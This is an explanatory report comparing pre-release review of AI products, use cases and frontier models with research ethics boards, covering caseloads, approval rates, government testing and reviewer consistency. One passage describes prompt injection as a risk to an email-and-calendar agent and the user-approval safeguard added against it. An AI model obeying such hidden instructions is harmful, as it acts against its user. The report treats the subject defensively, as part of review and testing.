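# Reviewing AI systems before release as their number grows: what research ethics boards show about consistency, delay and rubber-stamping

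## What is pre-deployment review, and why compare it with research ethics boards?

Pre-deployment review is an examination of an AI model, product or use before release, in which the reviewers can approve it, require changes to it or stop it. A team that tests a model and publishes the results, but has no say in whether the model is released, has produced evidence for a review rather than conducted one. Companies review their own systems, and government agencies review some of the systems they buy or oversee. Outside evaluators also take part, often by supplying evidence for someone else's decision.

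The questions reviewers ask depend on what they are reviewing. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its reviewers have to consider what almost anyone could do with it, including whether it would help an amateur break into computer networks. A product or feature, such as a homework chatbot for teenagers, has a more definite set of users and its own safeguards, so reviewers can ask whether those safeguards work for those users. A use case is narrower still. It is the application of an AI system to a particular task in a particular organisation, such as a benefits office using a language model to sort incoming claims. Much of the risk then depends on local facts, such as who checks the sorting and what happens to a claim that is sorted wrongly. One model can support many products, and each product can have many use cases, so most of the things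 to review are use cases.

Across all of these, the number of cases is rising faster than the number of people qualified to judge them. Research ethics boards have a similar problem, with caseloads that have been rising for half a century. An ethics board is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. Americans call it an institutional review board (IRB), and many other countries call it a research ethics committee. Its members receive a written plan, the protocol, from an applicant who knows more about the work than they do and wants it approved. They have to predict harm to people who are not present. AI reviewers are in a similar position, though a released model can change and spread in ways that a single study does not. Ethics boards have existed long enough for auditors and social scientists to collect data on the effects of rising caseloads.

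### Where ethics boards came from and who sits on them

The American system of research ethics boards grew out of a scandal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recounts it in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). From 1932, the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of African American men at Tuskegee, some with syphilis and some without, to record the natural course of the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men with syphilis until an Associated Press article exposed the study in 1972. In 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act, which required any institution seeking federal health-department money for research on people to set up a board. Researchers funded by the department also had to obtain voluntary informed consent, according to the CDC's *Effects on Research*.

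Many boards existed before Congress passed the 1974 Act. In 1966 the Public Health Service extended a review requirement to all the outside research it supported, according to Fordham University's *IRB History*. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* includes a 1969 survey of 300 boards, of which 70% predated the 1966 policy and 34% had never modified or rejected a project. The 1974 Act made what had been an uneven practice a legal condition of funding. It also created a commission whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out the principles for review: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and weighing it against benefit) and justice in who bears the burdens. Federal agencies adopted a shared set of regulations, the Common Rule, in 1991. GAO counted about 2,300 boards in the United States, run by some 1,800 organisations.

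The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) requires a board to have at least five members of varying backgrounds, including at least one scientist, one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may answer questions about a study but may not otherwise take part in reviewing it. The board can bring in outside specialists, who do not vote. England's committees are larger and rely on volunteers. At the end of March 2024, 64 committees had 883 members, 47% of them experts and the rest lay people, according to the Health Research Authority's *Annual report research ethics committees RECs England*.

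To approve a study, a US board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, including the value of the knowledge gained. It must also find that participants are chosen fairly and that consent is properly sought and documented. Where needed, the study must have a plan for monitoring the data for signs of harm and for protecting privacy. Participants who are easy to pressure, such as prisoners or children, need additional safeguards. Under the regulations, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy.

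Not every study gets the same treatment. A risk tier is a class of cases that receives a set level of scrutiny, and the US system has three:

- **Exempt.** Certain low-risk categories, among them anonymous surveys and research on ordinary teaching methods, fall outside the main requirements. Someone still has to decide that the exemption applies, and federal guidance advises that this should not be the investigator. A few exempt categories need a limited check by the board.
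- **Expedited.** The chair or one or more experienced members review the study without a meeting. The study must be on a federal list of eligible categories and carry no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in a routine examination.
- **Full board.** Everything else goes to a meeting with a majority of members present, including a non-scientist. Approval takes a majority of those present.

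### One protocol from submission to approval

Suppose a hospital researcher wants to know whether an AI system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, gets patients treated sooner than the usual checks do. The researcher writes a protocol describing who will take part, what will happen to them and what could go wrong, and sends it to the board's office with a consent form.

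The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide from a clinical-trials policy centre, offers a decision tree for this kind of study. The first question is whether the activity is research, meaning a systematic investigation intended to produce generalisable knowledge. If the hospital were switching the system on only to improve its own wards, the answer would probably be no, and an ethics board would generally not have to review it. This is one reason organisations need some other review for their AI use cases. This study is research, it involves living patients, and the AI is the intervention itself rather than a tool for a task such as transcribing interviews. The reviewer therefore asks where the algorithm came from, what its maker intended it for and how it was validated. If the answers lack detail, the reviewer sends the protocol back for more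 information.

The next step is to assess risk. A missed warning could delay treatment, and a false one could lead to drugs that a patient does not need. That is more than minimal risk, so the protocol goes to the full board. If the researcher had only run the system on old records and recorded nothing that could identify the patients, the study would probably have been exempt. A side study that took a small blood sample from each volunteer might have received expedited review.

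At the meeting, the members may like the study but ask for changes before approving it, such as a rule on when nurses can override the system and a consent form that explains false alarms in plain words. Enrolment begins once the researcher has made the changes and the board has approved the study. The board continues to oversee the study after that. It re-reviews full-board research at least once a year until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains, must normally approve changes before they take effect, and can suspend the work after unexpected serious harm. Hospital officials can turn down a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one without the board.

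### How rubber-stamping and checklist drift would look

Rubber-stamping means approving cases without scrutiny that could have changed the outcome. Identifying it requires knowing whether the reviewers would have decided differently if the protocol had been worse. Someone could test this with a seeded test case, a made-up or altered submission with a known flaw, to see whether the reviewers find it. Records of how reviewers work are weaker evidence but easier to collect. Reviewers who never open the attachments, or who spend the same two minutes on a drug trial as on a survey, are unlikely to be examining submissions closely enough to change their decisions.

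Checklist drift is a review board's gradual shift from judging harm to checking that forms and documented steps are complete. Because the shift is gradual, it shows up only in comparisons over time. An observer could take a board's letters to applicants from different years and count how many requests concern danger to participants and how many concern signatures, templates and missing fields. Another sign would be a harmless study waiting months over an incomplete form while a riskier one with perfect paperwork is approved quickly. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants researchers to be free to choose their own board, calls much the same thing "proceduralism". Drawing on the sociologist Sarah Babb, it attributes the problem to universities' fear of federal sanctions after a wave of enforcement around 1998 to 2002.

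The two failures can look quite different from outside. A rubber-stamping board raises few objections, while a board with severe checklist drift may be very busy and ask for changes to every protocol it sees.

### Why a high approval rate proves neither

UK research ethics committees approved about 95% of the studies on which they gave a final opinion in 2025. The Health Research Authority's *Research Ethics Committee review* reports that 3,990 studies received a final opinion, and its *Public involvement data analysis report 2025* reports that 3,801 received a favourable one.

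An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well a board reviews. Two boards could each receive 100 protocols, five of them dangerous. If one reads every protocol and refuses the dangerous five, while the other refuses five at random, both have an approval rate of 95%. But the second board has a more than 75% chance of approving all five dangerous protocols.

Boards often ask for changes or more information before they approve an application. In England in 2023/24, committees first gave a provisional opinion to 70% of the applications other than drug trials that went to a full meeting. The applicant then had to resolve an ethical issue or supply more information. Of 608 drug trials that got a provisional opinion, 574 (94%) were later successful and 27 (4%) were not. Studies of boards elsewhere also find far more requests for changes than refusals. They include two American studies in the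 National Academies' catalogue, *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military*, *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* on one Italian committee, and *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*.

| Boards and period | Approved as submitted | Comments, changes or more information | Refused | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
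| 61 US institutions, 1974–75 | 44% | 50% | not given | National Academies |
| One US teaching hospital, 168 new protocols (published 1984) | 27.9% | 72.1%, including 7.7% deferred | 0 | National Academies |
| Israeli military, 329 proposals, 2013–15 | 51% | 41% | 6% | *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military* |
| One Italian committee, 822 opinions, 2014–18 | 54% | 45.5% | 2.4% | *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues* |
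| One Kyrgyz committee, 138 applications, 2018–22 | 55% | 45% | 0 | *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee* |

These categories do not match exactly across studies, and four of the five rows describe a single committee, so small differences between rows mean little. The share approved without changes can also be much lower. *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), cites a study for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in which boards approved fewer than 20% of proposals as submitted and rejected few outright.

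Approval rates do not include every study that review prevents. At the US teaching hospital in the table, the board deferred 13 protocols. Researchers revised nine and won approval but dropped the other four, so four studies did not happen even though the board recorded no rejections. In the Israeli military, a preparatory stage stopped 13 of 377 proposals before the board saw them. Applicants also tailor proposals to the board's known preferences or give up before submitting. A social scientist in *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines* described abandoning experiments "over the mere thought that I wouldn't get approved". Approval rates cannot measure this effect, which may be harmful, since nobody examined whether the experiments themselves were harmful.

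Procedure also affects the numbers. An American expedited reviewer cannot disapprove a study and can only refer it to the full board, so the regulations make the refusal rate for expedited review zero. English committees can give drug trials only a provisional opinion at first review, because the applicant receives the committee's final decision together with the medicines regulator's.

How often reviewers request changes is only a rough measure of how closely they scrutinize a submission.

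A board can ask for many changes without making anyone safer. The survey of 61 US institutions found that 14% of boards modified every study they saw, and that the changes mostly concerned consent. Yet the consent forms' average scores for readability and completeness did not change significantly after review. The Italian committee requested revisions in 21% of its opinions in 2014 and 57.5% in 2018, and legal and administrative corrections were among the main reasons. In the US survey, at least 96% of board members and researchers agreed that review had protected participants at least to some extent, but insiders' opinions are not enough to establish that it did. GAO found in 2023 that the two federal agencies overseeing the boards had never assessed how well reviews protect people, partly because they lacked validated measures.

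### More cases, the same reviewers

Expert time is scarce, which limits how many applications England's research ethics committees can review. Each of the 64 committees schedules ten full meetings a year, with room for four or five applications at each. Together they have between 2,560 and 3,200 places a year, and in 2023/24 they reviewed 2,445 applications at full meetings. If applications doubled and nothing else changed, the committees would have no room for about 1,700 or more in the first year, and the backlog would grow by the same number in the second.

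New applications are only part of an ethics board's work. Bell, Whiton and Connelly (1998), in *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491*, estimated that 491 American boards carried out 284,000 reviews in a year, of which 105,000 were first reviews. The rest were yearly re-reviews and amendments to studies already under way. England's committees handled 6,181 substantial amendments in 2023/24, nearly two for every new application. AI systems also change after release, so counting only launches would understate the work of reviewing them.

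When the number of cases rises but expert time stays fixed, either the queue grows or reviewers have to adapt. They can spend less time on each case, review a smaller share of cases, or change how they review so that an hour of expert time covers more.

Ethics boards have deliberately tried the last two. A revision of the Common Rule, fully in force by 2020, widened the exempt categories and ended routine re-review for many minimal-risk studies. It also required single-board review for most federally supported research at several US institutions, meaning that one board reviews a study for all participating sites. The other institutions sign a reliance agreement, a contract by which one institution accepts another's ethics review in place of its own. However, a distant board may not know the local context, such as state law or the patients a hospital serves. England sends applications without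 material ethical issues to small sub-committees, which handled 790 in 2023/24.

Recruiting can add some expert time. England appointed 291 committee members that year, but 161 left, many of them citing other work or personal commitments, and new members need training before they add much capacity.

Of the four responses, spending less time on each case is the hardest to see from outside. A longer queue shows up in waiting times, and a narrower scope or a new procedure has to be written into the rules. But a board that halves the time it spends on each protocol can still report the same approval rate, along with shorter waits.

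## How many AI systems are reviewed before release, and by whom?

Companies and governments often publish the number of AI cases but usually not the number of reviewers. Their counts also measure different things. Companies count the reviews they carried out in a year, while governments count the uses of AI in their inventories, including some not yet in operation.

### Companies

Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). That is about ten a day over a year of 250 working days. England's research ethics committees, with their 883 part-time volunteers, reviewed about the same number of applications at full meetings in the whole of 2023/24.

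Microsoft describes its release reviews at length but doesn't say how many people do them. Ten full-time reviewers could do all the reviews if each took one expert a day, but Microsoft would need fifty if each took a week. Software does some of the work by assigning requirements to each product based on employees' answers to a few factual questions.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team reviews cases with higher stakes. A product qualifies if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides which patients get care first would qualify. The team received more than 450 submissions in the same twelve months, or nearly two per working day. Some of these may also be among the 2,500. The team has processed over 1,900 cases since 2019, averaging roughly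 240 a year before the latest year. More than 30% of the recent cases involved AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using other software) or similar autonomous features.

One of those agents was Copilot Cowork, which can send emails and manage calendars in a user's work account. The Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, identified the main risks. One was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. The developers then ran tests designed for the product and added several safeguards. For example, Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or modifies anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original instructions. Members of the public and more than 250 clinicians took part in testing Copilot Health, which answers medical questions.

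Most products can't have received that much attention. The red team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, about one and a half times as many as the year before. Unless a typical operation covered more than a dozen products, most of the 2,500 reviews did not include one and relied on other checks, such as the product team's own assessment and automated tests. Microsoft's account of its release reviews also doesn't include the number of products that reviewers stopped, delayed or changed, so the figures show very little about the reviews' effect.

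Meta does even more reviews. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, puts the number of risk and compliance reviews at tens of thousands a year, or at least 80 per working day and possibly more than 300. These reviews cover privacy, safety, security and legal compliance for new products and features in general, so an unknown share have nothing to do with AI. AI now does a first pass in most cases. Protti gives no staffing figures either, so the time experts spend on each case is unknown. At 20,000 reviews a year, ten full-time experts could give each case about an hour, and 80 could give each a day.

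### US government agencies

Federal agencies must report their uses of AI to the White House Office of Management and Budget. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The government labels 445 of these "high-impact," which means they must meet minimum risk-management practices. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the high-impact uses, nearly half. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report theirs, so the true total is higher.

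News outlets disagree about how fast the inventory is growing. GovExec reports an increase of 105% over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports "nearly 70%". Both use essentially the same 2025 total, so their 2024 figures must differ. GovExec uses 1,757 for 2024, whereas a rise of nearly 70% implies about 2,130. Most likely, agencies added entries after the first 2024 count came out, and the two outlets used different versions. Agencies do revise these lists, and several changed theirs in 2026.

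Neither percentage is a good measure of how much more AI the government is using. NASA reported 425 use cases, up from 18, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to report research and development uses it used to leave out. Without NASA, growth falls to about 50% measured from the larger 2024 figure and about 83% from the smaller one. Even 50% in a year is a lot for reviewers to handle, but some of the remaining growth probably also reflects better reporting.

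The inventory counts uses rather than reviews. Most entries are pilots or uses that agencies have yet to deploy, and about 9% are uses that agencies have already retired. A use can also stay on the list for years without needing a new review each time it is listed. High-impact uses require more work, and agencies had until spring 2026 to bring them into line with the minimum practices or stop using them. If Veterans Affairs examined all 215 of its high-impact uses in the year before the deadline, it averaged almost one every working day.

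High-impact uses seem to have grown more slowly than the inventory as a whole. They made up 12% of it in 2025, compared with roughly 16% in 2024 for the two categories that the label replaced. Using the larger 2024 total, their number rose from about 340 to 445, or some 30%. But the definition changed between the two years, and agencies decided that another 110 uses they had presumed to be high-impact did not qualify, so the number of risky uses may have risen faster.

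The agencies review their own uses. NASA told FedScoop that all of its use cases had been through an impact assessment, which would mean 425 assessments. Neither outlet reports how many people conduct these reviews across the government.

### Frontier models

Far fewer frontier models need review, but each one takes much more work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests them for the government. CAISI and its predecessor have had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

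If the count starts with the 2024 agreements, CAISI has averaged about two evaluations a month. NIST does not report how many of them took place before a model's release, so that number could be well below 40.

The testers look mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Developers often give them versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so they can see what it can do when it doesn't refuse. Running a standard set of questions is easy, but finding out how capable a model is takes more work. The Institute for Progress, in an estimate of what CAISI needs, explains that testers have to try many set-ups because a model's performance depends heavily on the tools and instructions around it. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem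 by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty.

CAISI has little money for this. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. The president requested $27 million for 2027. The current budget is not in dispute, but the $84 million is an advocate's estimate, because the think tank has been campaigning for a larger CAISI.

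The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two ratios are closer than they look because the Associated Press leaves out the loan, and both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

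CAISI's headcount is harder to establish. The Institute for Progress assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for around 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing. CAISI is also not about to grow much, since NIST (2026) listed its frontier assessment team as not hiring at the end of September. The White House removed one director in April after four days, the next resigned within months, and in November CAISI still had no permanent director.

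The UK institute's extra capacity is reflected in the safety test reports that developers publish. According to Transformer, the report OpenAI released with GPT-5.6 and the one Anthropic released with its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. This is imperfect evidence, since CAISI may have reported problems that the companies kept confidential, especially if it found them in classified tests.

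Outsiders have had less information since June, when officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Since the order, NIST has posted work on two Chinese models released after it, a joint evaluation with the UK institute, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. The Associated Press therefore went too far when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump had decided that the government should call AI "Super Intelligence".

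### The federal framework of June 2026

CAISI can test a model, but it has no power to stop a release. In the summer of 2026, other parts of the government began stopping releases.

The change started in April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order on frontier models (Tillipman, 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). It required officials to develop classified tests for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", a decision made by the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", a select group given early access partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Under the order, the framework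 cannot be interpreted as authorising mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw both from public use. They returned on July 1, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration cleared the model for a broad launch on July 8, according to a news report in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but had still not made it public by mid-October.

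Anthropic's models were already on the market, so the government was recalling a product. With GPT-5.6, it held back most of the launch for twelve days and then let it proceed. Only the second case was pre-deployment review in the full sense.

Whether this amounts to licensing is disputed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did, because the government now decides which models need its attention, who gets them first and when the public can have them. The main evidence against this is the order's wording. No law requires a developer to wait for permission, and OpenAI described what it received as a request. The central question is whether a developer could have refused, and OpenAI's compliance doesn't settle it. The company had just seen the government force a competitor's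 models off the market, but it also had ordinary commercial reasons to keep the government happy.

Tillipman thinks the pressure will come mostly through federal purchasing. All five developers want federal business, and an agency can favour suppliers whose models have been through the government's tests, or make the tests a condition of a contract. This happened with cloud security, where a federal programme that began as guidance became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. If Tillipman is right, the framework could become nearly compulsory even if nobody calls it a licence.

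Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order has most of what a workable system needs but should have been mandatory.

The missing criteria seem a more serious problem than the choice of label. An applicant turned down by an American ethics board can at least argue about whether it applied the published criteria properly. The threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, and the order gives developers no right to see the government's assessment or challenge the result. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI were treated differently because their models posed different risks. There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train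 their models to pass. Tillipman accepts this but argues that the government could publish the method and the standard, and keep only the threat details classified.

It is also unclear how much the testing affected the decisions. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline, but according to Transformer the results had little influence on the decision, which senior officials and presidential advisers fought over. CAISI provided evidence for a review that other people conducted. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Being closer to the people who decide could give their findings more weight, but critics who spoke to the Associated Press worry that it could also lead the centre to soften what it reports.

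TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Trump and the leading AI companies agreed to a separate voluntary safety pact in late September. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were complying.

### Different limits at each level

If CAISI has 43 staff and completes 24 evaluations a year, it can spend at most about 450 working days of staff time on each. The real figure must be much lower, because the staff also write guidance and work with other agencies. At 100 days per evaluation, Microsoft would need 1,000 full-time reviewers to examine its 2,500 products in the same depth, and Meta would need at least 8,000. No company is likely to hire that many, so most products and use cases will get a much shorter review even if budgets grow.

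Reviews of frontier models are limited mainly by the small number of specialists and the deadlines they work under. A research ethics board that runs out of time can let its queue grow, but a team with 30 days of access has to skip some tests or continue testing after the first users have the model. More money would help by paying for more testers and computing.

It would help much less with use cases, where the reviewer needs to know things that a specialist in Washington doesn't. Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 of the federal use cases. Thorough testing of the model behind it could reveal a tendency to invent facts, which would be useful to everyone who relied on the model. But one of Veterans Affairs' high-impact uses is summarising clinical data, and somebody at the hospital has to find out whether doctors check the summary against the record before acting on it, because the danger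 depends on that.

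## Do different reviewers reach the same decision on the same case?

Ethics boards that review the same case seldom reach opposite verdicts. They disagree much more often about the risk tier, and nearly always about the changes the applicant should make.

Most of the evidence comes from multi-site studies. For decades, a researcher who wanted to run one study at 40 American hospitals usually had to send the same protocol to 40 boards, and some researchers wrote up the responses. These reports have two opposing biases. Applicants wrote them, often in frustration, so the worst experiences are the most likely to be published. But a study that reaches 40 hospitals is usually strong, so the boards had little reason to refuse it. They could disagree more about weaker proposals.

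### Verdicts

*Differences between research ethics committees* (Edwards, Stone and Swift, 2007) reviewed 26 articles and found only five in which one board approved a study and another rejected it.

Boards can also agree because they follow each other. Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, describe two studies, one on children with a possible inherited disease and one on stroke patients, that went to a series of German and Austrian boards. The boards made 34 decisions and objected to neither study. However, each study's coordinating board had already approved it, and the other boards knew this. In four cases a board accepted the earlier decision without its own review. The coordinating boards had asked for 19 and 15 changes, while no later board asked for more than ten. That could be because the first round had fixed most of the problems,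 or because the later boards reviewed the studies less carefully.

Two British experiments did more to keep the committees independent, and both found more disagreement. For *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues sent 18 real applications to all three committees in one English health region in 2004 and 2005. One committee took the lead on each application and wrote to the applicant. The other two received it among their ordinary business as a dummy that was not labelled as one, though members may sometimes have guessed.

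All three committees gave the same decision on 11 of the 18 applications. Six applications were refused by at least one committee, but only one was refused by all three. For the other five, the result depended on which committee was in the lead. On one application, one committee refused, another asked for changes or more information, and the third ruled that it fell outside its remit.

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, submitted the same trial to 12 UK committees whose members didn't know that anyone else was reviewing it. The trial compared continuing milk feeds with pausing them while premature babies had a blood transfusion, both of which are common practice. Babies would be enrolled unless their parents opted out. Nine committees approved the trial and three refused it because of the opt-out, which one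 of them called "recruitment without consent". A fourth committee also called the opt-out unethical at first, but changed its mind when the researchers sent more evidence.

Two committees picked at random from the twelve had a 41% chance of reaching opposite verdicts. Such disagreement is probably less common in practice, because the researchers had decided in advance to insist on the opt-out, whereas an ordinary applicant might have added a signature line and won approval. The sample was also partly self-selected, since 61 of the 88 committees invited declined to take part.

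### Noise, and how to measure it

Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, while bias is an error that the reviewers share. If every board underestimates a drug's danger, the boards are biased but not noisy. If half overestimate it and half underestimate it, their average estimate could be exactly right even though most of the individual decisions are wrong.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, divide inconsistency into several parts, and the English experiment has examples of two. First, some reviewers are stricter overall. One of the three committees refused five applications, and the others refused two each. Second, reviewers differ in what they are strict about. One of the more lenient committees refused an application for which the strictest committee asked only for changes or more information. Making the strictest committee more lenient would not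 fix that kind of disagreement. A third part is variation within one reviewer, who may decide differently when tired or after a run of bad applications. Neither British experiment could measure this, because neither sent the same application to the same committee twice.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two boards reach the same decision. This can be very misleading when almost everything gets approved. If two boards each approved 90 of the same 100 protocols, choosing independently and at random, they would still agree on about 82 of them on average.

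| | Board B approves | Board B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Board A approves** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **Board A refuses** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The boards agree on 84 protocols, which sounds good. But two boards that approved 90% of protocols by drawing lots would both approve 81% of them on average (0.9 × 0.9) and both refuse 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82% without reading anything. Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance would produce:

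kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The low agreement is also visible in the table, where Board B approved eight of the ten protocols that Board A refused.

The English experiment had a milder form of the same problem. Pairs of committees agreed on 76% of comparisons, but their mix of decisions would have produced 66% agreement by chance. (Like the researchers, I count the single outright approval as a request for changes.) The resulting kappa is 0.286, which Angell and colleagues describe as "slight" agreement. With only 18 applications, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.73, so the result is compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to quite a lot.

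Kappa has weaknesses too. When refusals are rare, a few cases can change it a lot. If the two boards in the table had agreed on four refusals instead of two, with each still refusing ten, raw agreement would have risen only from 84% to 88%, but kappa would have tripled to 0.33. Kappa also requires a range of cases, so it can't be calculated for the trial that went to 12 committees. For someone worried about harm, the chance that a second board refuses what the first one refused is often a more useful measure. In the English experiment it was 44%, based on only nine refusals.

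High approval rates make the rarity of opposite verdicts less reassuring. UK committees approve about 95% of the studies on which they give a final opinion. Two committees that approved studies at random at that rate would agree more than 90% of the time.

### Risk tiers

Boards disagree more about how much scrutiny a study needs. McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues surveyed 42 American centres taking part in one study of the genetics of cystic fibrosis, and 31 replied (*Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study*). Their boards rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review and 24 gave it full board review.

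Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) designed an observational study at 43 Veterans Affairs medical centres to qualify for expedited review. Although the sites all belonged to one government department, between them they used every level of review in the American system. Robertson quotes the results in *Variability in Local IRB Regulation*: ten sites gave the study expedited review, 31 required full review, one exempted it although it didn't qualify, and one rejected it as too risky.

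If the researchers were right about the proper tier, 31 boards used meeting time on a study that one experienced member could have reviewed. An overloaded system can't absorb many mistakes like that. The one board that exempted the study made a different kind of mistake, because it removed scrutiny that the rules required. Counting both mistakes as "inconsistency" hides the fact that the first wastes expert time while the second could expose people to harm.

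Boards disagree partly because the tiers depend on terms such as "minimal risk", which they interpret differently. Shah, Whittle and colleagues, in *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), asked 188 board chairs to rate the risk of particular procedures in research on children. Of these chairs, 81% rated a single blood draw as minimal risk, while 23% gave an allergy skin test that rating. Another 43% rated the skin test as a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27% as more than a minor increase.

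If a procedure offers the child no direct benefit and its risk is more than a minor increase over minimal, an American board ordinarily can't approve it on its own authority. More than a quarter of the chairs would therefore have blocked a skin test that almost a quarter considered as safe as everyday life. The chairs answered a telephone survey without a full protocol or colleagues to discuss it with, so whole boards might differ less. But in expedited review the chair often decides alone.

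### Requested changes

Stair, Reed and colleagues (2001) submitted a standard protocol for an asthma trial to the boards of 44 centres, mostly through their emergency departments. The boards asked for an average of 3.5 changes each. According to Kästner's team, 91% of the boards wanted changes to the consent form, but only 43% wanted changes to the trial itself. The German and Austrian boards focused even more on paperwork. They asked for 65 changes to consent documents, of which 23 concerned matters such as readability and grammar and two concerned the risks of the intervention.

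Two boards may ask for the same changes, so a long list of changes is not necessarily evidence of noise. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, tested this by comparing committees' minutes. They used minutes from two exercises in which the Health Research Authority, which oversees England's committees, had sent one real application to a group of them, and from the trial with premature babies.

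In one exercise, 15 committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. They made 315 comments on 130 different themes. Only eight themes, such as whether the trial would detect side effects, were raised by more than half the committees. In the other exercise, 20 committees reviewed a study of "safer sleep boxes" for babies who share a bed with a parent. They raised 87 themes, of which 14 were raised by at least half the committees.

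Trace and Kolstoe then scored each committee by the share of its themes that were also popular with the others. A committee that raised 35 themes, five of them popular, would score 0.14. The average scores were 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for the premature babies. Only one committee across the three exercises scored above 0.5.

So a committee mostly raised points that most other committees, given the same papers, did not. Many of these points were probably trivial. In the herbal medicine exercise, 37 of the themes were about the information sheet for participants, and more than a third of the committees picked up only four of those. But the score doesn't show whether a committee was fussy or unusually perceptive. If one committee found a dangerous drug interaction that 14 others overlooked, the discovery would lower its score.

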